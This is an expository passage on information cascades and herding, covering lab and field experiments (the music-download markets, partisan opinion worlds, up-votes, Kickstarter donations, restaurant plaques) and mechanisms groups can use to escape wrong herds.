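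People seem to double-count more often when it is harder to work out who copied whom. Chandrasekhar and colleagues note that Choi, Gale and Kariv found behaviour consistent with Bayes' rule in networks of three people, while Corazzini and colleagues found double-counting in networks of four, where people passed on exact numbers. Dasaratha and He describe a similar contrast in an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker. When people chose one at a time and saw every earlier choice, many responded sensibly, though some double-counted. When four people chose at once in each period, double-counting explained more of the choices, and few people subtracted the repeated information as a Bayesian would.

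According to *Learning Through Imitation*, participants in that four-at-a-time game would have done much better if they had ignored their predecessors and relied on their own signals. In most of the other experiments here, people gained from watching others, but less than they could have.

But complexity can't be the whole explanation. Dasaratha and He also cite work by Enke and Zimmermann, who found that many people neglect overlap between sources even in simple settings where the experimenters create the overlap mechanically.

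### Which model fits better?

In the sequential model, people always take the action they think more likely to be right, while in the random-actions model, they choose in proportion to their beliefs. The cleanest test of this difference is the behavior of the first person in each of Dasaratha and He's sequences, who saw nobody else's guess and had been told the exact probability of each answer given their signal. If these people had chosen in proportion to those probabilities, they would have followed their signals about 69% of the time, but they did so 93.8% of the time. In the follow-up, the 416 people who saw only their own signals followed them 81.7% of the time.

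People roughly choose the likelier action with some mistakes, and neither rule describes this correctly. Goeree and colleagues estimate λ at 4.23 in the version of their model where people overweight their own signals. The table compares the curve for this λ with the two simpler rules.

| Belief in action 1 | Chance of taking it: in proportion to belief | Always the likelier action | Estimated curve with mistakes |
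|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | a tie | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 100% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

This difference matters a great deal for the random-actions model, because its odds formula fails in large groups if people exaggerate their beliefs even slightly when they act, and the laboratory curve exaggerates them strongly. Suppose a very large office starts with a shared belief of 0.6 in tool 1, and everyone updates as in the random-actions model but chooses according to the laboratory curve. The average belief would almost certainly climb to about 0.98 and stay near there. Chance would no longer decide the winner, though about one person in 60 would still open tool 0 on any given day.

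The λ in that calculation comes from a game with a right answer and cash prizes. Choices driven by habit or social pressure, which the random-actions model is meant to describe, may follow a flatter curve. None of these experiments directly tested the model's updating rule, in which people's beliefs drift towards their neighbours' actions over many rounds.

The experiments are weaker evidence on whether beliefs reach certainty, because most of them recorded only guesses. Çelen and Kariv did elicit beliefs, but Goeree and colleagues chose not to, partly because paying people for their stated beliefs creates incentive problems. They inferred beliefs from their fitted model instead, so the rising confidence they report is partly an assumption of the model. The breaks are better evidence, because people who were certain of the crowd's answer would ignore a contrary ball, and many students didn't.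 The villagers in the stuck clans could have been nearly certain or had only a slight preference, since their guesses would look the same either way.

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) studied herding among language-model agents in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*. In each agent, a language model reads a text, and a separate component applies Bayes' rule to the model's output and to earlier agents' choices. They proved that a chain of such agents ends in a cascade, even if the agents share a limited number of private observations, and illustrated the herding with tasks such as identifying users who post hate speech. The herding results largely from this design, so it is weak evidence about how language models behave when they read one another's answers directly.

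## Would popular outcomes differ if history were rerun?

Laboratory subjects copy one another and sometimes herd on the wrong answer, but this doesn't show whether luck decides which songs, products or opinions become popular. If luck does, a second run from the same start could produce a different winner. A real market runs only once, so sociologists have built small markets they can run several times.

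Experimenters randomly assign each arriving participant to one of several separate "worlds". Participants see what earlier participants in their own world chose and know nothing about the other worlds. Every world starts with the same options and no earlier choices, and random assignment makes the populations alike on average. Some participants go to a control world instead, where nobody sees anyone else's choices.

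Researchers define an option's quality as its popularity in the control world, where people choose independently. They also use the control world to measure how much results vary by chance, since even two groups of independent choosers rarely choose in exactly the same proportions. Copying has made the outcome less predictable only if the influence worlds differ from one another by more than this chance variation.

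With so few worlds, the design can show that outcomes vary, but it can't measure how likely each outcome is. If an option wins in four worlds out of eight, its true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Researchers would need about 100 worlds to estimate a chance near one half to within ten percentage points. The design also can't separate luck in who arrives first, which matters in the sequential model, from luck in what each person happens to do, which matters in the random-actions model.

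### Forty-eight unknown songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them free songs by 48 little-known bands. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people went to the control world and about 700 to each of eight influence worlds. People in the influence worlds saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

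Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For a fair comparison, they randomly split the control world into two halves of about 700 people and repeated the split 1,000 times.

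In both experiments, all eight influence worlds were more unequal than the control world, and songs' market shares varied more from world to world. Both effects were larger with the sorted list. Quality still mattered, since the best songs seldom did poorly and the worst seldom did well, but the success of songs in between could vary almost without limit.

The sorted list also made popular songs easier to find, so the second experiment combines the effects of copying and visibility. The markets were also small. A typical participant listened to one song and downloaded none, and the average song had about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment and 21 in the second. Salganik and colleagues expected larger crowds to produce similar results, because both measures had levelled off by the end.

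### Do better songs catch up?

Van de Rijt (2019) drew a different conclusion from the same data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. He divided each world's downloads into earlier and later halves and compared the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking in the control world. The table shows the average rank correlation across the eight influence worlds, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The benchmark is the correlation for an equally large random sample of downloads from the control world, where nobody could copy.

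| | First half of downloads | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, random grid | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Benchmark without copying | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, sorted list | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Benchmark without copying | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. By the second half of the first experiment, people who could see the download counts ranked the songs almost the same way as people who chose independently. With the sorted list, the gap shrank by about two thirds but did not close. The benchmark is probably a little too high because its sample comes from the same downloads that define quality, so the real gaps may be smaller.

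Both findings can be true. Salganik and colleagues compared market shares and counted every download from the start. Two worlds can rank the songs in the same order even if the top song has 10% of downloads in one and 20% in the other. Van de Rijt accepts that copying made market shares more unequal but denies that it usually keeps a worse song ahead of a better one.

He suggests that the early mismatch arose because nobody could try all 48 songs. The first participants sampled a few at random and often missed the best ones. Later participants tried popular songs first, and these tended to be good, so copying may have helped good songs spread.

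In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the effect of false popularity. Partway through two of their worlds, they inverted the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared at the top with the highest download count. Van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 pairs of songs in which this swap put the worse song ahead. The false counts brought the worse songs extra downloads, but their lead then shrank in every pair. Even from the bottom of the list, the song that had been most popular got more downloads among the later half of participants than the song that had replaced it at the top, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before all the better songs had recovered.

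### When can a false lead last?

Whether a worse option stays ahead depends on how strongly people respond to its popularity. Let s be the share of earlier people who chose it, and f(s) the chance that the next person does. Van de Rijt points out that the group can lock in on the worse option only if it reaches a point where that option is ahead and

f(s) ≥ s.

If newcomers choose the leading option less often than their predecessors did, its share falls. In one example, 15% of people would choose the worse option on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happen to pick it. If newcomers go halfway between their own taste and the crowd, 55% of them choose it. That is still a majority, but the lead shrinks because 55% is far below 95%.

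More generally, suppose people give weight c to the crowd and 1 − c to their own taste. Then f(s) = (1 − c)b + cs, where b is the share who would choose the option independently. If c is below 1, s drifts back towards b. In the random-actions model, people copy in proportion to what they have seen, so c is 1 and s has no tendency to return to b.

This drift can be very slow. After n choices, the gap between s and b is roughly proportional to 1/n^(1−c). If c is 0.5, the gap halves each time the number of choices quadruples. If c is 0.9, it halves only when the number of choices grows about a thousandfold, so a false lead could last longer than most products stay on the market, even though it would eventually disappear.

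Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with 5,068 online workers, who made seven choices between pairs of options such as wallpapers, pieces of music and film stars running for president. Without information about others, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option of each pair. In the main condition, he gave that option a false lead, with about 93% of the invented choices (more than 100 against fewer than ten). The first 100 participants chose it about half the time, which implies a c of only about 0.3. Later participants preferred the other option, and all seven false leads eventually reversed.

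The experimenter deliberately picked options that people found hard to choose between, which should have made the false lead more persuasive. But participants could always see both options and their exact counts. People who know only which option is ahead may respond quite differently.

### Parties that swap sides

A fairly weak tendency to follow the leader can preserve an accidental lead. Suppose that people see which option leads but not by how much, and that 62% of them choose the leader. A 55% share then grows to 62% and stays there, because the signal doesn't weaken when some people go against it. In van de Rijt's terms, f(s), the probability of choosing an option with share s, is 0.62 for every s above one half, so it exceeds s until the share reaches 62%.

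*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with ten worlds each and 4,581 participants in total, split equally between Democrats and Republicans. Participants said whether they agreed with statements on up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, they first saw which party had been more likely to agree so far, and their answers updated this information for the next person.

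In the first experiment, 62% of answers in the influence worlds matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, compared with 51% in the control worlds. The average gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed was about 10 percentage points or less without influence. With influence, it was 29 points among people who identified strongly with their party and 21 points among the rest.

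On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. When Macy and colleagues compared influence worlds two at a time, the parties had swapped sides on an issue 49% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. The partisan gaps in these worlds were therefore larger but less predictable than those among people who answered independently.

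The positions of the first ten people in a world correlated at 0.67 with those of everyone after them. The control worlds predicted positions in the influence worlds less well, with a correlation that Macy and colleagues give as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. The early positions partly reflect how much each issue appeals to each party, so they aren't pure luck.

The second experiment used the same issues and the same signal, but participants first had to explain their party's position and predict, for a chance to win $100, which party would agree more. This probably drew their attention to the issue itself, and 38% of their predictions went against the trend they had just seen. The control worlds now predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). The amount of luck in the outcome therefore depends on what people think about before they answer,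 not only on the issue.

Macy and colleagues looked for the drift back toward quality that van de Rijt had found. They saw none in either experiment, though they couldn't rule it out over a longer run. They had chosen the coarse signal partly to prevent such a drift, and they defend it as realistic because people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing the exact figures. This seems right for party politics, but less so for songs and books with published sales.

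### One false vote, one early donation

Researchers can also experiment on a working website by giving randomly chosen items a small early push and comparing them with items they left alone. This shows what the push caused, although it doesn't rerun the whole market.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tried this on a news site where readers could vote comments up or down. According to the encyclopedia article *Social influence bias*, their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments, of which 4,049 received a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote. MIT News reports that the next viewer was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment that had received a false up-vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the false up-vote raised final scores by 25%, so its effect lasted.

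The false down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Some readers added down-votes of their own, but others corrected them with up-votes, and the two responses cancelled out. Models that treat both actions alike, such as the random-actions model, would predict the same response to false up-votes and false down-votes. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that readers of this site might have been inclined to vote positively. Herding also varied by topic, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news.

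Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, describes four experiments by van de Rijt and three co-authors on other websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they picked 200 projects that had no funding and donated to 100 of them at random. Other donors then gave to 70% of those 100 projects, compared with 39% of the rest. The average number of later donations rose from 1.11 to 2.49.

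One donation therefore led to about 1.4 more, but this doesn't imply a runaway process. Suppose each donation directly prompts 0.58 others, each of those prompts another 0.58, and so on. The total is 0.58 + 0.58² + 0.58³ + …, or about 1.4, and the chain dies out because each step is smaller than the last.

Additional early donations also brought diminishing returns. In a second test, 32% of projects with no initial donation attracted other donors, compared with 74% of those with one and 87% of those with four. The difference between one and four could easily be due to chance. Van de Rijt also reports that the early donations made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal.

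On the review site Epinions, researchers picked new reviews that they judged very helpful and gave that rating to a random subset. After two weeks, these reviews had received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others. In another comparison, four initial ratings did no better than one. The Wikipedia experiment covered only the most productive 1% of editors. The researchers gave awards to a random subset of them, and a month later these editors had received more awards from other editors than the rest had.

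In the fourth experiment, adding a dozen signatures to online petitions had no significant effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated it with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of added signatures. This time, adding more signatures led to more later ones, but the effect was small. A visible signature count alone is probably not enough to make a petition succeed.

### Learning from popularity, or just noticing it?

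An up-vote or a donation may persuade people that something is good, but it may also just make them notice it. *Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2007) separated these effects in a Beijing restaurant chain with about 60 hot dishes on its menu. In five restaurants, randomly chosen tables had a plaque listing the previous week's five best-selling dishes. In four others, randomly chosen tables had a plaque listing five "sample dishes", three of which were also best-sellers, though the plaque didn't say so. The remaining tables had no plaque.

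The best-seller plaque raised demand for the top five dishes by 13% to 18%, or 13% to 20% in the version Cai and colleagues published in 2009. The sample plaque had no significant effect, so drawing attention to dishes wasn't enough to raise demand. Tables were assigned plaques at random, so shared tastes and food quality can't explain the difference between tables in the same restaurant. Network benefits are also unlikely, because strangers' earlier orders don't make a dish taste better. Cai and colleagues didn't test for a wish to conform, but they argue that diners feel little pressure from customers who have already left.

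The chain kept the plaques after the experiment, so a dish that made the top five by chance might have stayed there. Suppose a place in the top five raises a dish's sales by 15%. A dish that displaced a better one by luck could keep its place only if demand for it without that boost were no more than about 13% below demand for the better dish, since 1/1.15 is about 0.87. Luck could therefore decide between two dishes of nearly equal appeal, but a much better dish would soon regain its place.

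People seem to rely on popularity most when they know little themselves. Cai and colleagues found modest evidence that popularity had a stronger effect on infrequent customers. *The influence of food recommendations* (Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres, 2022) found that "most popular" was the only recommendation that significantly raised demand, and that it worked only on people from outside the region.

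Without random assignment, researchers need another way to rule out shared circumstances. Cai and colleagues describe a study by Conley and Udry of pineapple farmers in Ghana. When people the farmers got information from had a good harvest, the farmers copied the amount of fertiliser those people had used, and they moved away from it after a bad harvest. The pattern didn't appear in the farmers' choices for maize and cassava, which they already knew how to grow, and this suggests that shared soil or weather didn't cause it. But the farmers could see harvests as well as actions, so they had more to learn from than colleagues who see only screens.

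In *A tale of two food stands*, Fishman, Fishman and Gneezy (2019) studied students who regularly chose between two similar, adjacent food stands. The researchers wanted a setting where explanations other than observational learning were implausible. The students had little reason to follow others for company, and neither stand was much easier to notice. The students' choices were consistent with observational learning.

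Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study by Zhang (2010) in which patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A run of refusals alone is weak evidence of herding, since patients also refuse bad kidneys. The researcher has to show that patients responded to the earlier refusals and not just to the same defects in the kidney.

Experts respond to their peers too. In *Physicians’ Responses to Other Physicians’ Online Drug Reviews*, Ibuka and Nakajima (2026) ran a field experiment in an online community where physicians rated drugs with or without seeing reference ratings. Those who saw the reference ratings moved strongly towards them. This makes agreement among physicians weaker evidence about a drug than the same agreement among independent raters.

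### Did any winner take everything?

No option drove out all the others in any of the markets with separate worlds. In the first music experiment, every song was downloaded at least once in seven of the eight influence worlds. The parties in Macy and colleagues' worlds often took opposite sides, but many members of each party disagreed with their own side. However, these participants each answered once, and a few hundred answers per world are too few to rule out the very slow herds that the random-actions model predicts in large groups.

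Copying can also widen a deserved lead. In one of van de Rijt's seven choices, about environmental ideas, 31% of people choosing independently picked the less popular option, but only 23.5% did when they saw honest counts that started from zero. The better option still won, but anyone who judged its quality by its popularity would have overestimated it.

The closest thing to a winner-takes-all outcome came when popularity limited what people could choose. In another condition of the same experiment, van de Rijt showed each participant only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded that choice automatically. With a share s for the worse option, the next choice goes to it with probability

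s² + 2s(1 − s)f,

where f is the chance that someone who sees both options picks the worse one. This is at least s whenever f is at least one half. The worse option no longer needs newcomers to favour it as heavily as their predecessors did, because a bare majority of those who see both options is enough.

In two of the seven choices, 54% and 55% of the people who saw both options picked the worse one, and the group locked in on it. At the initial false lead of 93%, only about 13% of newcomers would see both options, and 86% would see only the worse one. Someone who hears about new software only from colleagues may likewise never learn that a better tool exists.

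## How can a group avoid or escape a wrong herd?

A wrong herd lasts because its members' choices add no new evidence. To end it, someone has to reveal evidence that copying would have kept hidden. This often leaves that person worse off, because someone who can already see the crowd usually does better by following it.

### One revealed signal

Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publishing one more signal, no more accurate than each person's own, could make the next person rely on their own signal again. In the office with 70% signals, a cascade stays fragile however long it lasts.

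Suppose tool 1 has a thousand users although tool 0 is better. The public odds on tool 1 are still only 49 to 9. One colleague then tells everyone that their own trial favoured tool 0, which cuts the odds to 7 to 3. If the next colleague's trial also favours tool 0, the evidence is evenly balanced, so they follow their own trial and open tool 0. Choices now reveal trial results again, and the office has a 59% chance of ending up with tool 0. If tool 1 were better, the same announcement would lead the office to the wrong tool only about 5% of the time.

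Announcing a signal helps even if nobody knows that the herd is wrong. If a randomly chosen colleague announces theirs, whichever tool it favours, the accuracy of later colleagues rises from 84.5% to 89.7% on average.

But the effect of a public review depends on when it appears. Suppose a magazine review is right 71% of the time. If it appears before anyone in the office has chosen, everyone follows it and is right only 71% of the time. If it appears once a cascade is under way, later colleagues are right 88.5% of the time.

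Bikhchandani et al. also note that a cascade can break just because the right answer may have changed. Suppose both tools get a major update that may have made each equally likely to be better. If colleagues put the chance of such a reshuffle at 42% or more, their confidence that tool 1 is better falls to 70% or below, and the next colleague goes back to trusting their own trial.

A group can also get more evidence from the same people by changing who goes first. When a colleague whose signal was right 71% of the time chose first, everyone copied them. If that colleague goes second, both of the first two choices reveal a signal, and the office's accuracy rises from 71% to about 81%. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, and US Navy courts still use a similar order.

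### Letting some people decide alone

A group can get much more independent evidence if several people choose before seeing anyone else's choice. Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, examined this strategy for a planner who wants good decisions and for a firm that wants sales, and argued that it could explain some of the promotions firms run.

Suppose the first eleven colleagues in a large office choose alone, and everyone after them sees all the earlier choices. If each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, later colleagues choose correctly 94.9% of the time instead of 84.5%. The first eleven are right only 70% of the time, but would have averaged 80% if they had watched one another. Together they make about one extra mistake, and the higher accuracy of about a dozen later colleagues makes up for it.

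In *Multi-Issue Social Learning*, Bahar, Arieli and colleagues (2016) simulated groups in which each person's private signal was right 60% of the time. They looked for how many people should choose first, without seeing anyone else's choice, to produce the most correct choices across the whole group. The table compares their results with the average accuracy when everyone sees all earlier choices.

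| Group size | Nobody isolated | Best number of early deciders | Accuracy with early deciders | Accuracy with batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 68.0% | 10 | 70.3% | 72.4% |
| 50 | 68.5% | 16 | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| 70 | 68.7% | 22 | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| 100 | 68.9% | 30 | 79.0% | 81.1% |

In the last column, people choose in batches, and each person sees all the earlier batches but nobody in their own. This works better because a later batch can add independent evidence if the first one was nearly evenly split. Isolation helps a group of 30 only slightly, because a third of its members have to choose without seeing anyone else's choice. As a group gets very large, the number of early deciders should grow, but their share of the group should shrink towards zero.

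An organiser often doesn't know who will choose first. Bahar and colleagues therefore propose a network with a few "celebrities", who see everyone else's choices, while ordinary members see only the celebrities' choices. In a large group, many ordinary members will probably choose before any celebrity does, and so follow only their own signals. The first celebrity to choose can then follow the majority of these many independent choices, and later members can copy the celebrity.

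Celebrities can help a group avoid a wrong herd because they usually choose after hearing from many people outside their own circle. In simulations with 1,000 people, 20 of them celebrities, and private signals that were right 70% of the time, 96.7% of choices were right, compared with 84.4% when everyone saw everyone. In contrast, the "royal family" in Mossel, Sly and Tamuz's example misled the public because its members relied mostly on one another.

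Isolating people from each other's choices can also lose information. Someone who knowingly goes against a long run of choices shows that they have strong evidence, but the same choice made in isolation might reflect only weak evidence. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, show that full visibility can therefore be better when strong evidence is common and ordinary evidence is weak.

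Suppose some people have proof of which tool is better and the rest have ordinary signals. Three colleagues choose in turn, and the third sees both earlier choices. If ordinary signals are right 70% of the time, letting the second colleague see the first one's choice helps the third only if more than about 32% of people have proof. If the signals are right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 13%, because the evidence hidden by copying is less valuable.

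### How many independent people does a group need?

A group can get independent evidence without planning who will supply it. In *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018), each person has some chance of ignoring the crowd and following their own signal. Others know these chances, but they can tell that someone ignored the crowd only when that person goes against the herd. If signals are right 70% of the time, 70% of the people who ignore the crowd go against a wrong herd, but only 30% go against a right one. Later people can therefore judge whether the herd is right by how many have broken from it.

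If too many people ignore the crowd, their own mistakes keep the error rate high, but if too few do, a wrong herd can last through a run of bad luck. The best compromise is for the t-th person to ignore the crowd with probability c/t, where c depends on the accuracy of the signals. The chance of error then falls in proportion to 1/t, and no other choice of probabilities makes it fall faster.

When private signals are right 70% of the time, c is about 24 and person t has about a 7/t chance of being wrong, so the thousandth person is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. The first 24 people should all follow their own signals, but only about 90 of the rest of the first thousand need to. Even in a group of a million, it is enough for about 280 people in total to follow their own signals. Acemoglu and colleagues' random network learned so slowly because it had only about 14 independent people in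 the first million.

Mild overconfidence doesn't rule out a wrong cascade. Peres and colleagues cite a model by Bernardo and Welch in which some people overrate their own signals. If these people still give the crowd some weight, the chance of a wrong cascade persists.

Someone who acts alone for the group's benefit can lose a lot. In the office cascade, a colleague whose trial favours tool 0 has only a 30% chance of being right if they open that tool, compared with 70% if they follow the herd.

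### Asking people what they found

People in a herd may already have the evidence that would correct it. Telling others that their own trial favoured tool 0 is much easier for a colleague than switching from tool 1, and they can do it while still using tool 1.

It helps to ask people for their reasons as well as their confidence. A colleague who is 70% sure of tool 1 may have seen nobody else's choice and run one trial that favoured it. But someone who saw two people choose tool 1 and then ran a trial that favoured tool 0 would also be 70% sure of tool 1. Listeners who hear only the stated confidence can't tell which tool each person's own trial favoured.

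One yes-or-no question per person can be enough for a group to learn the truth. In *Social Learning with Questions*, Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian (2018) kept the sequential model, in which everyone sees all earlier choices, but let each person also ask their immediate predecessor a question from a shared guidebook. During a herd on tool 1, people use these questions to find out and pass on whether several trials in a row have favoured it. If signals are right 70% of the time, the chance that three given trials in a row all favour tool 1 is 34% when it is the better tool and less than 3% when it isn't. If no long enough run turns up, the evidence against tool 1 grows until someone has good reason to leave the herd.

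This scheme needs many people to ask questions whose answers can't help them, just so they can pass the information on. Schoenebeck and colleagues assume that asking takes no time or effort and that everyone knows the guidebook. They also assume honest answers, reasoning that people who have already chosen gain nothing by lying. But a colleague who has just persuaded their manager to buy tool 1 may have a reason to lie.

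### Agreed rules

A group can also agree on a rule for who will ignore the crowd. Cheng, Hann-Caruthers and Tamuz (2018), in *A Deterministic Protocol for Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, divide the queue into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. One person in each block follows their own signal, and everyone else follows the balance of their own signal and those revealed signals.

The signals revealed so far determine who must reveal theirs next. Colleague 1 always follows their own signal. If it favours tool 1, colleague 3 is next, and otherwise colleague 2 is. If colleague 1's signal favours tool 1 and colleague 3's favours tool 0, colleague 5 is next. As the blocks grow, each person's chance of having to reveal a signal shrinks towards zero, so everyone's chance of being right can approach 1. If the rule instead fixed in advance who reveals, those people would always be wrong 30% of the time.

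Learning is slow under this rule because only ten of the first 1,023 people reveal their signals. If each signal is right 70% of the time, someone near the thousandth place who can use the revealed signals chooses correctly about 90% of the time, and someone near the millionth place about 97%. The people who reveal their signals have no selfish reason to do so, and Cheng and colleagues leave open how to give them one.

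### Rewards for going against the crowd

*Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) shows how people should act if they care about those who choose later, and how payments could make selfish people act that way. In its opening example, a professor and then a student each choose between two kinds of research, H and L, only one of which will succeed. The strongest possible signal for H only doubles the odds on it. A selfish professor who initially gives H less than a one-third chance therefore always chooses L, and the student learns nothing from that choice.

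A professor who cares only about the student's success should sometimes choose H even when L is more likely to be right. If the professor starts with a 30% belief that H is right, they should choose H whenever their signal raises that belief above about 37%. Either choice then gives the student some information.

If the starting belief is below one fifth, even this professor should always choose L. A choice of H could never raise the student's belief above one third, so the student would choose L whatever their own signal. Similarly, in a long queue, the more weight people give to those who come later, the stronger the evidence they should require before ignoring their own signal and following the crowd. Some cascades are still worthwhile as long as later people count for less than earlier ones.

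Smith and colleagues also found that people should lean harder against an action as the public belief in it grows. This result requires a condition that many standard continuous signals meet but the office's two-valued signals don't.

Smith and colleagues' payment scheme rewards people according to how much their choices improve later decisions. When there are only two possible actions, someone outside a cascade earns more if the next person makes the same choice. The next person also has private evidence, so their agreement suggests that the choice was right. Smith and colleagues compare this with the way academia rewards authors for citations. Joining a settled cascade earns nothing, because it doesn't change the public belief. But whoever runs the scheme has to know how accurate people's private evidence is, and someone has to fund it.

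### Less contact, or later contact

If choices can wait, everyone can form an independent judgement first. Suppose ten colleagues write down their preferred tool before looking at each other's screens. If each person's private signal is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Anyone using a worse tool can switch after the count.

A website could similarly hide download counts until enough people have chosen. But popularity can help people find good options when there are too many to try, as van de Rijt suggested for the music market.

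Keeping people partly apart for longer may also help. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found in simulations that a scientific community can be more reliable if its members know less about one another's results. Suppose an old treatment works half the time and a new one works slightly more often, but doctors don't know the new one is better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently seems better and shares the results with their neighbours.

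If every doctor hears about poor early results for the new treatment, the doctors may all abandon it. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake, even though doctors share their results and not only their choices. In a sparser network, some doctors don't hear the bad news and keep testing the new treatment. Sparser networks also learn more slowly, however, and Zollman found this trade-off between reliability and speed to be robust.

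*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that the benefit of having fewer links depends on the model's parameter values and fades as the problem gets easier. If the new treatment works 51% of the time and each doctor gives it to 1,000 patients, about a quarter of doctors will see it work less than half the time. With 10,000 patients each, only about 2% will. Bad luck is then unlikely to end the research early, so limiting contact mostly slows the research down.

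Cutting links is therefore risky for a group that doesn't know how hard its problem is. Zollman (2012) found in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* that more contact sometimes helps groups reach both agreement and the truth, but not always.

### What happens when people try these remedies?

Dasaratha and He's follow-up experiment comes close to testing whether early independent deciders help, because the first 32 people in each group saw nobody else's guess. Later participants in dense networks were about as accurate as those in the original experiment, where people could copy from the start. This comparison is rough because the follow-up participants made more mistakes in general. The later participants would have done much better by following the majority of the independent guesses they saw, so collecting independent evidence isn't enough if people don't use it well.

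In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, only about one in five of the wrong cascades that broke was followed by a correct one. This is much lower than the 59% calculated for the office, partly because most of the students had weaker signals. A contrary choice is also weaker evidence than a revealed signal, because it may be a mistake.

People may also pass up independent evidence when they have to choose between it and seeing what others did. In *Information Choice in a Social Learning Experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018), subjects chose between a private signal and seeing earlier guesses. Once they could see at least two guesses, most were biased towards the guesses. By contrast, people in the usual cascade experiments get a private signal automatically and tend to give it too much weight. A group that wants its members to use independent evidence should therefore provide it by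 default.

Concern for others may make people less willing to follow the crowd. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer that found contrarian behaviour among altruistic participants. Macy and colleagues' second experiment suggests that prompting people to think about an issue before they answer may also help.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether limiting contact helps. Noguchi and colleagues cite work by Lorenz and co-authors in which social influence weakened the wisdom of crowds, and work by Becker and co-authors in which it improved collective accuracy. Schoenebeck and colleagues' questions and Cheng and colleagues' rule are supported by mathematical proofs, not experiments with people.

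### Following a large majority

Seeing one more person's choice can't make a rational person worse off, because they can ignore it. But as Noguchi and colleagues point out, they may copy that choice, and others then learn less from what they do. The group can therefore be worse off even when each person does what is best for themselves.

A newcomer who finds a thousand people using tool 1 should ask how they came to agree. If they formed a cascade in the sequential office, they are right 84.5% of the time, so the newcomer should also use tool 1 unless the newcomer has contrary evidence that is right more often than that. If the newcomer also learns that eleven of the thousand chose alone and split eight to three for tool 1, those eleven choices by themselves give odds of 69 to 1 in its favour.

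If the thousand people instead agreed by copying one another's random actions, they are right only 58% of the time, and the newcomer should trust a single trial that is right 70% of the time over all of them. A newcomer who thinks a cascade and random copying are equally likely explanations should estimate that the majority is right about 71% of the time, which only just outweighs a contrary trial.
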